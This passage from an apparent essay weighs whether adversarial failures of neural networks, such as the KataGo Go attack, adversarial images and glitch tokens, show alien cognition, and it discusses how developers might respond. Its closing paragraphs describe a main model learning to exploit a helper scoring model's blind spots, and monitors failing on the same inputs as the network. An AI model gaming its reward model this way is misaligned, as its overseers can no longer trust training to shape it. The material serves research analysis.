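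Several of the failures in earlier sections could involve artefacts. On Wu's theory, an inflated count of liberties comes from applying a counting method to a ring, and someone who knew this could use the inflated count to detect rings. Li and colleagues found that many fragile image features were much less useful under other methods of training, as we would expect of artefacts. But calling a pattern an artefact explains a failure only when someone can say which part of the processing produces the pattern and on which inputs. Nobody can yet do that for most of the faint patterns in photographs.

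### What a search for failures can show

Even a failure with a known cause may be weak evidence of how a system usually works if researchers found it through a targeted search. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each can go up by one level, go down by one or stay the same, the image has 3^3,072 possible versions, or more than 10^1,465. If the network misclassified only one version in 10^1,000, it would still misclassify more than 10^465 of them. Random testing would almost certainly never find one, but a search guided by the network's gradient might.

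Bayes' rule shows how much such a discovery should change our minds:

new odds of alien cognition = old odds × P(discovery if alien) / P(discovery if not)

Suppose a thorough search would find an absurd failure in 99% of systems with alien cognition and 95% of systems without it. Finding such a failure would then multiply the odds that a system has alien cognition by only about 1.04. People select further by sharing the weirdest results.

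This argument weakens conclusions about how often a system fails or how strange it is on average, but some unusual failures are still informative. Psychologists deliberately look for pictures that mislead people, and have learned from them how vision accounts for shadows. The details of a failure can also be much more informative than the fact that it happened. Almost any learned Go program might lose to some odd strategy, so KataGo's defeat is weak evidence by itself. Wu's experiments with broken rings are better evidence, because they show what the failure depends on.

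### Performance, competence and fair tests

A failure can also come from the conditions of a test. Firestone borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form. Babies' poor control of their hands hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface.

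Fair tests can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee might fail to speak only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who used sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone takes this as much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their failure to speak.

Firestone draws three rules from studies that compare people with machines. Researchers can give machines human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did by blurring images the way the eye does. They can give people machine limits, such as a fixed list of labels. Or they can adapt the task to each. For example, people recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly once the patch shrinks past a certain point. Networks seemed to get worse gradually on patches that researchers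 had chosen by testing people, which suggested a fundamental difference. When another team chose patches by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

One failure remained after these checks. Several image networks could not learn to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still close to chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the shapes were easy to see. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the competence, though a different design could learn the task by brute force.

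*GlitchPatch* is a good example of the distinction, because the same model often answered correctly when given the string in different tokens. KataGo's failure is more like the one in Nim, since more search and practice did not remove it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) also applies the distinction to language models.

"Competence" can mean different things, which weakens the distinction between competence and performance. KataGo is competent at Go if that means winning against normal opponents, but not if it means correctly judging whether any group is safe. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (2021), Buckner warns that people can then mistake differences in what they value for differences in the evidence. Someone could also excuse every failure as a performance problem, unless they have to name the obstacle in advance and show that the system succeeds without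 it.

Buckner's main target is what he calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of our own. In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on a familiar adult's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. People make similar mistakes when they compare how many examples humans and networks need to learn. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so a baby who spends ten minutes with a new toy gets 6,000 to 7,200 views, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner thinks it fair to count those ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples rather than one.

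By this count, an amateur who has seen two dangerous rings has had thousands of views to learn from, but those views are much less varied than 10,000 different rings. KataGo therefore still seems to learn less from its experience than the amateur does.

Researchers can search for the image that most excites one part of a network. In one of Google's networks, this gave strange mixtures such as "pig-snails". Buckner also points out that the same kind of search on a neuron in a living monkey gives equally strange mixtures. This is a good reason to distrust such pictures as evidence about a network's concepts, even when they seem to reveal alien ones.

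Fairer baselines can remove a supposed difference between people and networks, but they can't show that the two work alike, because both may be unreliable and hard to interpret for quite different reasons. Buckner acknowledges a reviewer's concern that networks may be "myopic", meaning that they ignore relations between parts that are obvious to people.

### Whether language models are "irreducibly alien"

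Linguists have had a similar argument about language models. Resnik imagines visitors from space who learn to write by reading every text humans have produced, and asks why the processes in their heads should match ours. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to Resnik and others who doubt that models can teach us about human language. They answer the objection that what models learn is "irreducibly alien" partly by saying that systems with the same task often arrive at similar solutions. They point to experiments in which researchers found hierarchical grammatical structure inside language models and altered it to see how the output changed.

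Futrell and Mahowald also argue that an alien mechanism would be worth studying. In reply to Resnik's point that sharks can find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by using echoes, they say that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains were easy to examine. That is a good defence of studying language models, but in making it they accept that the models might work very differently from us.

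Futrell and Mahowald's evidence on learning bears more directly on inductive bias. In a study that Mahowald co-authored, language models found English easier to learn than every artificial "impossible" language tested, such as ones with rules unlike those of human languages. This suggests that the models' biases fit human language to some extent. People can also learn unnatural languages. In another experiment, they learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Futrell and Mahowald describe the biases of networks as soft preferences that make some patterns easier to learn without excluding the rest. This supports the view that differences in bias are a matter of degree, at least for grammar. The results don't explain glitch tokens or nonsense prompts, because they concern how models learn language rather than how models fail.

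### Patching failures or expecting more

These arguments have practical consequences, as a 2023 online discussion of the Go attack among AI safety researchers shows. One participant called the attack "a curiosity at best", arguing that it exploited a known weakness of one type of network and that more training would almost certainly fix it. Another replied that nobody had much reason to look for further weaknesses in Go programs, so a lack of new discoveries after the fix would prove little. The second participant asked the optimists whether they would bet at 1,000 to 1 that 50 researcher-years of work would find nothing else, and which systems they expected to be free of such weaknesses.

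The later experiments by Tseng and colleagues mostly favoured the second participant, since every defence they tried fell to a new attack.

If unfamiliar inputs are the main problem, developers should add training examples for each failure and have the system pass unusual inputs to a person. The weakness of this plan is again the measure of distance from the training data. A monitor that compares pixels would accept the altered panda, and one that uses the network's own features may fail on the same inputs as the network. Counting occurrences in the training data works better where it is possible, as with rare tokens.

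If the failures reflect a different way of generalizing, developers should expect more of them after every patch. One participant compared this with software security, where automated tools often find flaws in old programs that human reviewers had missed for years. Developers would run a new search after each repair and avoid giving attackers an unchanging copy of the system to practise on. They would also add a safeguard that works differently from the system, such as a few lines of ordinary code that count liberties for a Go program.

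The participants disagreed most about using one AI system to train another. In a common method, a helper model scores the main model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the helper has blind spots, the main model can learn to exploit them. One participant thought this would mostly make training less efficient, because people could keep correcting the helper with new examples. A member of the team behind the Go attack replied that the number of corrections needed might grow very quickly, and that people can't correct the helper on answers too complex for them to judge.

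Developers don't need to settle the philosophical question before choosing between these policies. After each patch, they can measure how much computation it takes to find the next failure. If the amount rises steeply, patching is working, and if it stays low, they should plan for more failures. In Go, after nine rounds of defence, finding a new attack still took little computation, but the attack rarely worked when the program searched more.
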